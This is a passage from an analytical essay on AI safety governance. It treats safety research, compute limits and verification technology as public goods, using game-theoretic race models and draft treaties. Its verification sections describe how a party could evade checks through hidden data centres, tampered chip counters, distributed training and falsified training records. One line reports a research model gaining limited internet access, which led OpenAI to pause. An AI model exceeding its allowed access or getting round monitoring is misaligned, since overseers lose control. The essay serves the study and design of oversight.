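A more serious objection is that a safety finding may also make AI more capable, so that one party's contribution increases another's risk. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. The technique made models more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it also made GPT-4 more useful. Guest and colleagues point out that a more useful product brings in money to train the next one. Knowledge from safety research can also help improve capabilities. The inventors of a method for handling longer texts credited research on how neural networks work inside, a field that many people fund for safety reasons.

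Competition can stop states from sharing safety research even when sharing would benefit them overall. Suppose sharing a finding would lower the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to each of two states. Each state gains 1 from the lower risk. But the finding also helps the second state catch up, so the leader loses 2 and the follower gains 2. Together they gain 2, yet the leader loses 1 and keeps the finding secret. The follower could compensate the leader for sharing, but it would need to know what it was getting.

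Safety progress can make an accident more likely. In the earlier race model, the leader invests 10, and a failure costs the leader and the follower 100 each. If the prize is 30 and the system has an 80% chance of working safely, the leader would lose 6 on average by deploying it, so it waits. Research that raises this chance to 90% makes deployment worth 7 to the leader, so it goes ahead. The follower now faces an expected loss of 10, and the two together are 3 worse off than if nobody had done the research. Guest and colleagues call this a "dangerous valley". More research can solve the problem, since at 95% the two together gain 8.5. A regulator with the power to block deployment could also keep the leader waiting until the system is that safe.

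The usual reply is that some safety work can be separated from capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues count incident response, monitoring for harmful content, auditing tools and shutdown mechanisms as separable. They regard technical alignment, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems as entangled with capabilities. The Singapore consensus agrees about supervision, warning that better methods could help developers build systems that people can't really monitor.

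The line is hard to draw in practice. Blomquist and colleagues put evaluation frameworks in both of their groups, and they cite interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, first as an example of entanglement and later as separable. Thinking Machines Lab is asking researchers to test a finer division, between skills within one field. Finding weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders. But the lab suspects that judging which problems are most urgent, detecting attacks and hardening systems help defenders more, while exploiting weaknesses and evading detection help attackers more. If so, a model could learn mostly the defensive skills.

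Guest and colleagues also doubt that accidental spillovers matter much, because so many people are already trying to improve capabilities on purpose. That doubt is reasonable for small projects. They worry more about large programmes with vague aims, where researchers can describe ordinary capability work as safety to get funding. A pooled project on the scale of CERN would be especially exposed to this.

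Guest and colleagues suggest sharing findings that remain risky only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps through national institutes. Such a finding is then no longer a full public good, because careful developers outside these groups can't use it and nobody outside can check it.

### Correcting a shortfall

A failing summation remedy is easy to overlook because work continues, and may even grow, while staying well below the level the group would choose together. Safety funding has clearly risen since 2020. But according to the Singapore consensus, investment in AI this year is on course to exceed the GDP of one of the world's thirty largest economies, and spending on capabilities still outpaces spending on safety. That gap doesn't show how much safety research would be enough. Good projects going unfunded would be better evidence of a shortfall. The Alignment Project rejected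 about twelve in thirteen applications, so some good projects may be going unfunded, though many of those rejected may have been weak.

Public grants are the usual remedy for undersupply, and matching limits how much private funding they displace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a less familiar remedy, in which the law would require AI developers to buy insurance from a mutual, a company owned by its customers. All developers would then pay into an organisation that has a reason to fund safety research. A developer could not free ride on that research without giving up its insurance, and with it the right to operate. This would suit exploratory work that no single developer wants to pay for.

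Duplication calls for better information rather than more money. If teams publish their failures and register their plans, they can avoid accidentally repeating one another's work, and funders can still pay for deliberate replications. A shared list of priorities is of limited help. The contributors in Singapore agreed on what to include in their list but not on how to rank it, so every team could follow it and still choose the same popular topic.

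The third sign of trouble is dependence on one funder. This does little harm in the three-lab model, because the next contributor steps in when the first one leaves, but real funders take longer. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and researchers' attention seldom move together and that one often lags the other by years. A laboratory that loses its main donor may have closed by the time a replacement arrives. Researchers also tend to propose what they expect a dominant funder to support, so that funder's blind spots become the field's.

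Having several medium-sized funders reduces both dangers. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research institute FAR.AI announced over $30 million from a group of such funders and said the mix would help it stay independent. But each funder may be tempted to give less when it sees the others giving. They could avoid this by making their grants conditional on one another, so that a donor who withdraws knows the others may withdraw too.

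## Compute limits: when one defector can undo the remedy

If one developer breaks a limit on computing power, the others cannot make up for it, because they can do no more than keep to the limit themselves. Funding for safety research is different, since another donor can take over if one stops paying.

### How a limit works

Most proposals for an international compute limit cap the computing power used to train a single model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and their reasoning. A model trained with more FLOP tends to be more capable, and a more capable model may be more dangerous. Compute is also much easier to track than algorithms, because large training runs need many physical chips, which come from few suppliers and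 which governments can find, count and withhold.

FLOP are only a rough guide to danger, because their link with capability is an observed pattern that could weaken. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or to include later fine-tuning and the computing power used to run the model. A cap on initial training alone would let developers put more computing power into the later stages.

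If nine of ten capable developers stay below the cap and the tenth trains a dangerous model above it, the danger remains, and the nine have given the tenth a lead. This is why people usually call a compute limit a weakest-link remedy.

### How many promises have to hold

If each of n actors complies independently with probability p, the chance that all comply is pⁿ. The table uses p = 0.95. Its last column gives the value of p needed for a 90% chance that all comply.

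| Number of actors | Chance that all comply, at 95% each | Reliability each needs for a 90% joint chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 77% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.5% |
| 193 (every member of the United Nations) | 0.005% | 99.95% |

Adding years lowers the chance of full compliance, just as adding developers does. If five developers each have a 95% chance of complying in any one year, the chance that all five comply for five years is only 28%.

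Real actors are not independent, which can help. In the best case, all breaches have the same cause, such as a war, so the actors comply or fail together, and the chance that all comply is 95% for any number of actors. In the worst case, each actor fails in different circumstances, and the chance is 75% for five actors and zero for twenty. Whether actors defect for the same reasons therefore matters much more in a large group than in a small one.

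### Who could break a limit

The number of capable actors depends on where the cap is. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. The table shows how many such chips it would take to reach various thresholds in 100 days. The thresholds come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues, which covers some laws as well as proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and others, and by the campaign group PauseAI.

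| Threshold in FLOP | Where it appears | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Less than one |
| 10²³ | Bilge's treaty | 29 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and others | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI, and the EU's AI Act | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, and a vetoed California bill | 29,000 |

The American and European thresholds trigger duties such as reporting but do not forbid anything. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds. A lower cap leaves a wider safety margin, but many more people can break it. A university department could probably get 29 chips, whereas 29,000 would be hard for anyone but a large company or a government to get.

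The concentrated supply of chips limits the number of capable actors. Only a few companies design the most advanced AI chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. A developer that can't buy enough chips can't break a high cap, even if it wants to.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If the computing power needed to train a given model halves every year, a model that takes 2,900 chips today will take about 90 in five years. For this reason, Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and other researchers recommend a review every couple of months. But if governments lower the cap to keep out the same models, more actors will be able to exceed it, and an agreement that began with a few large developers may eventually have to cover hundreds of small ones.

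Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, is another way around a compute cap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on output from its much larger model R1. They needed far less computing power than R1 did. Distillation can't produce a model better than the best one available, though, so it does little harm while everyone complies. After the first breach, it helps others catch up with the defector without breaking the cap themselves.

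Open-weight models could have a similar effect. If a defector published its model's weights, nobody else would need to train the model. Even a defector that kept its weights secret might have only a short lead, since open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones.

### A model of three racing labs

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a limit could achieve if it held. The paper studies a different kind of limit, a cap on the share of a lab's computing power used to make models more capable. It covers the "takeoff period", which starts with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field.

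Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for research and keeps that share for the whole period. Another 5% goes into safety research, and the rest serves customers. Total computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that uses a smaller share for research has more computing power when it reaches the later stages. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

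Slowing down reduces the danger because safety knowledge builds up over time, so people know more about controlling each new level of capability when it arrives. But it also exposes the labs to the danger at each level for longer. Gan sums the danger over the whole period as H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them hope to earn.

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay would lower H. In a race between N identical labs, each lab slows down only until

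V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much less a payoff is worth to a lab if it comes a month later. A month's lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by e^κ, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the right-hand side comes to 8.3% a month. Impatience contributes 0.25 percentage points of this, and competition for the prize contributes 7.5. The other 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

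A common rule that sets the same share for every lab removes the last two of these. No lab gets ahead, and the labs together bear all the danger that any of them creates. They slow down until V equals r, or 0.25% a month.

| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
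| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding labs makes each one race harder, since it has more rivals to win the prize from and takes a smaller fraction of the danger into account. With four labs, all the computing power not used for safety goes to research. These figures assume that the total danger at a given research share is the same for any number of labs. If each new lab brings its own danger, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. A large number of capable actors therefore makes joint compliance less likely and the race more dangerous if the agreement fails.

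Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that racing labs would choose a 50% share. The paper's findings are the 69 months, the 6% and the explanation of the gap. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

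The result depends most on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the exposure, and labs wouldn't slow down either when racing or under a common rule. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. It leaves out revenue from customers, foreign competitors and harm to anyone other than the labs. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose a 50% share, so the model can't reproduce the race it is meant to explain.

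### A strict weakest link or a milder one?

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves more than a quarter of what a common rule would, even if its rivals race. Under a strict weakest-link rule, it would achieve nothing in that case.

| Research share | Rivals' share if only one lab adopts it | Chance of catastrophe, one lab | Chance of catastrophe, all labs | One lab's part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
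| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab drops back, its rivals slow down a little because they have less to gain from speed. But if the prize were smaller compared with what the labs have anyway, a small step back by one lab would make the others speed up.

Gan does not report what happens if only one lab defects, but the paper's formulas allow a rough calculation. The next table covers every possible number of compliant labs, counting a lab as compliant if it keeps to the 0.06% share.

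| Labs that comply | Chance of catastrophe if the others stay at 50% | Chance if the others choose the most profitable share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| One | 61% | 57% |
| Two | 39% | About 17% |
| Three | 6% | 6% |

A lone defector nearly triples the danger compared with full compliance, but the danger stays far below that of an open race. The defector can finish in about 36 months with a research share under 4%, while its rivals need 69 months, so it has little reason to go faster.

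The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is the product of each lab's chance of not causing one, which is 63% at full speed and 98% at the common rule's share. If the defectors stay at 50%, the first lab to comply lowers the risk by 14 percentage points, the second by 22 and the third by 34. In Gan's model, then, a compute limit is closer to a weaker-link remedy than to a strict weakest-link one.

A compute limit depends more strictly on its weakest link when a single violation is more dangerous. Suppose one lab at full speed had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. The risk would be 99.9% with three labs racing and about 90% with one, so the first two labs to stop would give up their research for a small reduction in risk. People who think that a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly escape control should therefore treat a compute limit as strictly weakest-link.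 Those who put the danger from one project at a few per cent have good reason to want partial restraint too.

### An accord, a pause and some draft treaties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

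The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the labs race as before. The accord's audits could still lead labs to take more care, though the model can't predict whether they will. If every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, although the labs would offset part of this gain by raising their research share to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%.

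The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on a slower pace, they might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting output. Gan suggests the law could distinguish a limit on research from an agreement on prices, but does not claim an exemption would be harmless. A government that wants a common rule may have to impose one or explicitly permit the companies to agree on one.

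Nine days before the accord, OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pause bound no other company. In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3% to 32.7% if it falls eleven days behind two equal rivals, and to 17% if it falls a year behind. Companies can therefore pause briefly to fix a particular fault with little effect on their chances, and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix this one. Few companies, however, would risk pausing alone for long enough to let safety research catch up.

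Several draft treaties limit training compute, usually in tiers. Bilge would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would have a multinational consortium build all models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Besides policing the cap, a joint laboratory whose members share the results gives countries another way to get advanced AI, so those that fear falling behind are less tempted to break the cap.

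Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead. Developers could exceed the threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt projects with unacceptable risks. Governments may accept this more readily than a ban. But nobody yet knows how to test a model thoroughly enough to prove it safe, a limit the British institute has acknowledged in its own evaluations. A developer could therefore dispute a failed audit, possibly with its government's support, more easily than it could dispute a breach of a fixed cap.

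### Dealing with the least willing actor

Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, model when countries will stay in an agreement to supply a weakest-link good. Each country has an amount it would choose for itself, while the members of an agreement choose the amount that is best for them jointly. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. If all countries are alike, they don't need an agreement, because each already wants the same amount. If they differ and can't pay each other, every agreement that would increase the supply is unstable, because the least willing country does better by leaving. If they can pay each other, there is always at least one stable agreement that increases the supply and leaves everybody better off.

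In one example, four countries value the good at 4, 5, 5 and 10. When all four are in an agreement, the country that values it at 10 is 2.5 better off staying than leaving. The other three would together gain about 1.2 by leaving, so that country can pay them to stay. Without it, an agreement among the other three is unstable even with payments. A larger agreement can therefore be more stable than a smaller one if the extra member is willing to pay.

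By the same test, an agreement among A, B and C, the three labs from the earlier section, only just holds at the joint optimum, with a combined surplus of 0.02. If A left, it would still benefit from whatever B paid C to do, so A gains little by staying. When C is also tempted to get ahead, which raised its unit cost to 2.5, the three-lab agreement fails by about 0.8 even with payments. An agreement between A and C alone would hold, because A knows that C would contribute nothing without the agreement. B would stay outside and match them, and the chance of success would be 84%, though A and B would each prefer to be the one outside.

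Caparrós and Finus find that agreements between countries are most stable when one member is very keen and the rest are only slightly reluctant. The hardest case is one extremely reluctant member in a group that otherwise agrees. Unfortunately, the gains from an agreement are largest when the least willing member would do very little without one.

Assistance, such as lending engineers, helps an actor that is willing but lacks the means. One country could do another's share of the work on a shared safety measure, but if a country chooses to train a model, no other country can refrain in its place.

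Payment changes what an actor wants, and it may work best if it comes out of the prize. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75% to 12% without any cap if speed doesn't affect who wins the prize. Sharing the prize equally would have the same effect. Removing the competition achieves 91% of what a common rule would in the main case, but only 69% if a full-speed race carries a 25% risk, and still less if the labs already count all the danger they create.

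Publishing every advance immediately would also end the competition. Gan calculates that labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings to themselves. Immediate publication would also give the advances to foreign rivals and anyone else with enough chips, increasing the number of capable actors.

Denying an actor chips doesn't require its consent. If denial removed one of three labs from the race, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 53%, slightly lower than the 57% achieved when one lab holds back voluntarily. The remaining two labs would also slow down because they would have fewer rivals to beat. But denial requires every supplier to refuse, and it doesn't remove chips already delivered. It also gives the excluded country a reason to build its own chip industry, and if that succeeds, the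 others permanently lose the ability to restrict its supply.

A catastrophe that would ruin the defector too may not deter anyone, so a penalty may still be needed. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, both racers lose the same amount whichever system fails, so the size of the loss does not affect a racer's choice between going first and letting the other go first. A legal liability that falls only on the racer that deploys does affect that choice, and it ends the reckless deployments if it is as large as both racers' losses combined.

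That result applies to a race already under way. The paper contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two sides decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first. So it may be easier to agree on a limit early. Penalties for breaking the cap, such as fines or trade restrictions, can take effect before any harm occurs, which is an advantage over liability.

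The last option is to release the others from their duties if one party defects. Gan's payoffs give a rough estimate of how strong this threat is. If each lab's expected payoff is 100 when all three comply, a lone defector gets about 170 while the others keep complying, and they get about 53 each. If the others' duties lapse at once and all three race, each lab gets about 30. A lab that expects this does better by complying. The threat is also credible, because the others would want to race anyway once they knew they had a rival.

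However, a lapse clause makes the consequences of a breach much worse. One defector alone would raise the chance of catastrophe from 6% to about 17%, but the lapse raises it to 75%. The clause deters defection by turning a fairly mild weakest link into a strict one. This is worthwhile if breaches are deliberate and the parties respond to incentives, but not if a party might break the cap by accident or be wrongly accused of breaking it. A treaty could reduce the danger by letting duties lapse in steps, or only after the defector has had time to return to compliance. All of this depends on verification that detects breaches early.

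### Does everyone have to join?

A common objection to compute limits is that the world will never agree on them. In July 2026, the United Nations brought together all 193 of its members in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, as moving apart. Even if each government independently had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all 193 would comply is about one in 20,000.

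The usual reply is that only capable actors need to join. Most countries have no company that could train a model near a 10²⁶ cap and no prospect of buying the chips. Their refusal to sign would do no harm unless they let someone else build a data centre on their territory. If each capable actor has a 95% chance of complying, an agreement among five of them has a 77% chance of holding, and an agreement between two has a 90% chance.

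This reply is right that the group is small, but a small group can still struggle to agree, and the two actors that matter most to a compute limit may be the two that trust each other least. Caparrós and Finus show that under a strict weakest-link rule, no agreement can increase the supply unless it includes the least willing actor. A coalition of cautious countries that left out the most determined racer would change nothing unless it could keep chips from that racer.

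Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more hopeful in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should improve safety both alone and with others to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, neither government may need much persuading to hold back, and the main task would be to convince each that the other will do the same. There is also some public pressure for a deal. Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

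More actors will also become able to break the cap as algorithms improve. An agreement between today's leaders would need a way to admit these newcomers before they reach that point, and probably an incentive for them to join.

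## Verification technology: when one capable supplier is enough

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this an assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may refuse a deal that would benefit both, because neither can be sure the other will keep its word.

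A good way to check compliance would make a compute limit easier to agree on and keep. Every capable actor has to respect the limit, but one engineering group might be enough to invent the check, since every government could use a reliable method once it was published. Persuading them all to use it is a separate problem that follows a different rule.

### What a check has to show

A government could prove that it is keeping to a compute limit by letting a rival's inspectors read everything on its computers, but the inspectors would also see the weights of its best models, its customers' data and any military work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. A breakthrough would be a method that reveals only one agreed fact, such as that no training run exceeded the limit.

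Cryptography can do part of the verification. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. A common building block is the cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from a file. The code doesn't reveal the file, but it stops matching if anyone changes the file. A developer can hand over the code today and prove years later that the file it shows an auditor is the original.

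Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the task into four claims that a party has to prove:

- It trained its declared models, and produced their outputs, in the way it reports.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed rules.
- Its declared work accounts for all the computing in its known data centres.
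- It has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips big enough to break the rules.

A cheat will exploit whichever check is easiest to evade. If a system would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden data centre. The parts of a verification system therefore combine by the weakest-link rule, even if a single supplier builds all of them.

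A compute limit is among the easier rules to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, but no similar method can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious objection to a treaty about how models behave, but it matters less for a compute limit because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

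### The candidate methods and their state

Current rules rely mainly on what developers report about themselves, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules through hardware. The table shows the state of the main methods, based mostly on those ratings.

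| Method | What it checks | State |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Which chips are there and how they are connected | Usable now, but slow and not continuous |
| Power meters and infrared images | Whether a large data centre exists and is working hard | Usable now for rough detection |
| Timing signals to a chip | Whether the chip is where its owner says | Near-term, using software |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Needs research and development |
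| Confidential computing | Whether a chip ran an approved program, without revealing the data | On sale for ordinary security, but not ready for checking large training runs |
| Proofs about training runs | Whether a model came from the training that its developer describes | Needs research and development |
| Network taps | What data passed between computers | Small pilots in 2026 |

Verification methods that are ready today tend to be coarse. A power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that combines several signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work.

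Counting operations on the chip would be more exact. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version. It would take about another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

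A proof about a training run works by replaying parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data came next. The chips send the other side commitments to these records. Inspectors later choose a stretch at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next and check whether the results match. Both sides must trust the computer used for the replay, and researchers still lack reliable ways to detect records designed to pass the test.

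Network taps copy the data that travels between computers. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, the taps send the verifier only commitments to this data, which stays with its owner. The verifier then picks random samples for a sealed computer on the owner's site to examine. Suppose this computer examines one record in every thousand. It would have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one record from a forbidden training run that leaves 5,000, but only about a 10% chance for a small violation that leaves 100. Sampling therefore suits a limit on large training runs much better than a ban on every small misuse.

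Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought that devices outside the chip, such as taps, might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. By 2026 there were pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a trial system it is building on a rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. A rack holds far fewer than the 29,000 chips that could reach a 10²⁶ FLOP cap in 100 days. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues still called for more research and testing before the two countries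 could settle on practical arrangements.

Finding hidden data centres requires other methods, such as satellite images and intelligence work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses 10,000 H100 chips, or their equivalent, as the size at which outsiders can detect a facility. On the assumptions behind the earlier chip table, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁶ in about 290 days. A hidden facility just below that size could therefore break a low cap quickly, but would need most of a year to break a high one. The figure comes from a single analysis, and according to the paper, researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment.

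### How reliable a check has to be

A check can deter cheating without catching every breach. The working draft on low-trust verification assumes that members of an agreement will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. On that assumption, they have no incentive to cheat once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

Gan's payoffs give a rough estimate of how likely detection must be to deter defection. A lone defector gets about 170 if nobody notices and about 30 if detection starts a race at once. With a 50% chance of detection, it expects about 100, the same as it would get by complying, and any higher chance makes compliance the better choice. The required chance would be higher if the others took months to notice, because the defector would keep part of its lead.

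False alarms may cause more trouble than missed breaches. Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centres, and each centre's monthly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is then 87%. If an alarm released everyone from their duties, the agreement would soon collapse. But if the parties learned to ignore alarms, a cheat could blame a real breach on faulty equipment. The parties would need to agree beforehand on a series of closer checks that would establish whether an alarm came from an error or a violation.

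### Why invention is close to best-shot

Inventing verification technology is close to a best-shot problem because others can copy a working design. But one group's contribution is enough only if it is a complete system. Verification needs sensors, software to interpret their readings and a secure place to do the analysis, so ten groups that each build a better sensor still won't have a system if nobody writes the software.

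Independent verification systems can also be layered, so that one catches breaches another misses. If two independent systems each catch 60% of breaches, together they catch 84%. Baker and colleagues describe six such layers, three technical and three that depend on people: whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Invention is therefore better described as better-shot than best-shot, since a second, different design still helps.

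Who can supply a design depends on its method. New features inside AI chips might need help from leading designers such as Nvidia and Huawei. Devices outside the chip don't need the most advanced factories, so a startup, a university group or a medium-sized government could develop one. AI companies know best what normal training looks like, and states can offer secure sites and people skilled at breaking into secure systems.

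### Parallel attempts and the temptation to wait

Suppose that each attempt to build a verification system has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. With n attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Suppose also that five possible suppliers each value a working system at 10, and that an attempt costs 1.8.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value of the last attempt to its supplier | Value of the last attempt to all five |
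|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.60 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.28 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 4.1 |

The five suppliers as a group do best if all of them try, since even the fifth attempt is worth more to the group than twice its cost. But a supplier acting in its own interest will try only if nobody else does. It then gains just 0.2 after the cost of the attempt, while each of the other four gains 2, so each supplier would much rather wait while another tries.

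If the suppliers can't agree on which of them should try, there is also an equilibrium in which each decides at random. In this example, each tries with a probability of about 13%. The chance that nobody tries is then 50%, and the chance that anyone succeeds is only 12%, compared with 67% if all five try.

A government or foundation could fix this fairly cheaply by paying 1.0 towards each attempt. The supplier's own cost would then fall to 0.8, slightly less than the fifth attempt is worth to whoever makes it, so all five attempts would go ahead.

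Real suppliers have further reasons to wait. A chip designer that adds monitoring might lose customers to one that doesn't. A state that opposes compute limits may prefer that nobody can verify compliance, because that gives it a convenient reason to refuse them.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Their employers could fund much of this work, so the request looks partly like waiting for someone else to act. It may also reflect a real need, since a rival state might be reluctant to rely on a system designed only by American companies.

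### When duplication is waste

The 67% figure depends on the attempts failing for different reasons. Suppose all five groups rely on the same security feature inside AI chips. The feature has a 50% chance of being sound, and if it is, each group has a 40% chance of success. Each group's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds falls to 46%, and adding more groups could never raise it above 50%. If two of the five worked on network taps instead, with the same odds but an unrelated weakness, the chance would rise to 59%. A funder should therefore look for variety before it pays for more groups.

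Trying five approaches one after another is cheaper than trying them all at once, because the groups can stop at the first success, after about 3.4 attempts on average. But if each attempt takes two years, the fifth won't finish for ten years. Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that this period may last about as long as it takes to develop the controls. If so, running the attempts in parallel is worth the extra cost.

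Some duplication remains useful even after one developer succeeds. In the low-trust design, each side builds its own processor so that neither has to rely on the other's. Both sides process the same signal and compare the results. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore need two manufacturers, even if one inventor is enough.

### Where adoption changes the rule

A published design protects nobody until the parties install it, and this adoption stage is close to strictly weakest-link. If an agreement covers 200 data centres and the monitoring works properly in 199, a government that wants to cheat will use the other one. In Hirshleifer's example, the sea comes in over the lowest dike by accident, but a government planning a breach already knows which of its sites has the weakest monitoring.

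The first obstacle to adoption is distrust of the device. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer can't rule out a hidden function. Simpler devices are easier to trust because rivals can make them together in older factories or test them thoroughly. The equipment must also be cheap to install. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for equipment that fits existing data centres and costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

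Inspectors can't safely ignore small sites, even though a compute cap has a threshold, because a large training run doesn't need a single large building. Developers are getting better at training one model across many places, and Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, over ordinary internet connections. As these methods improve, inspectors will have to cover smaller sites and will have more chances to miss one.

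Some checks don't depend on the weakest participant. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by the access they need. Satellites need no permission, inspections need the host's consent, and some methods need rules about the chips themselves. A country can turn inspectors away, but an agreement can treat the refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation works roughly like this. The refusal then warns the other parties, although they still can't see what is inside.

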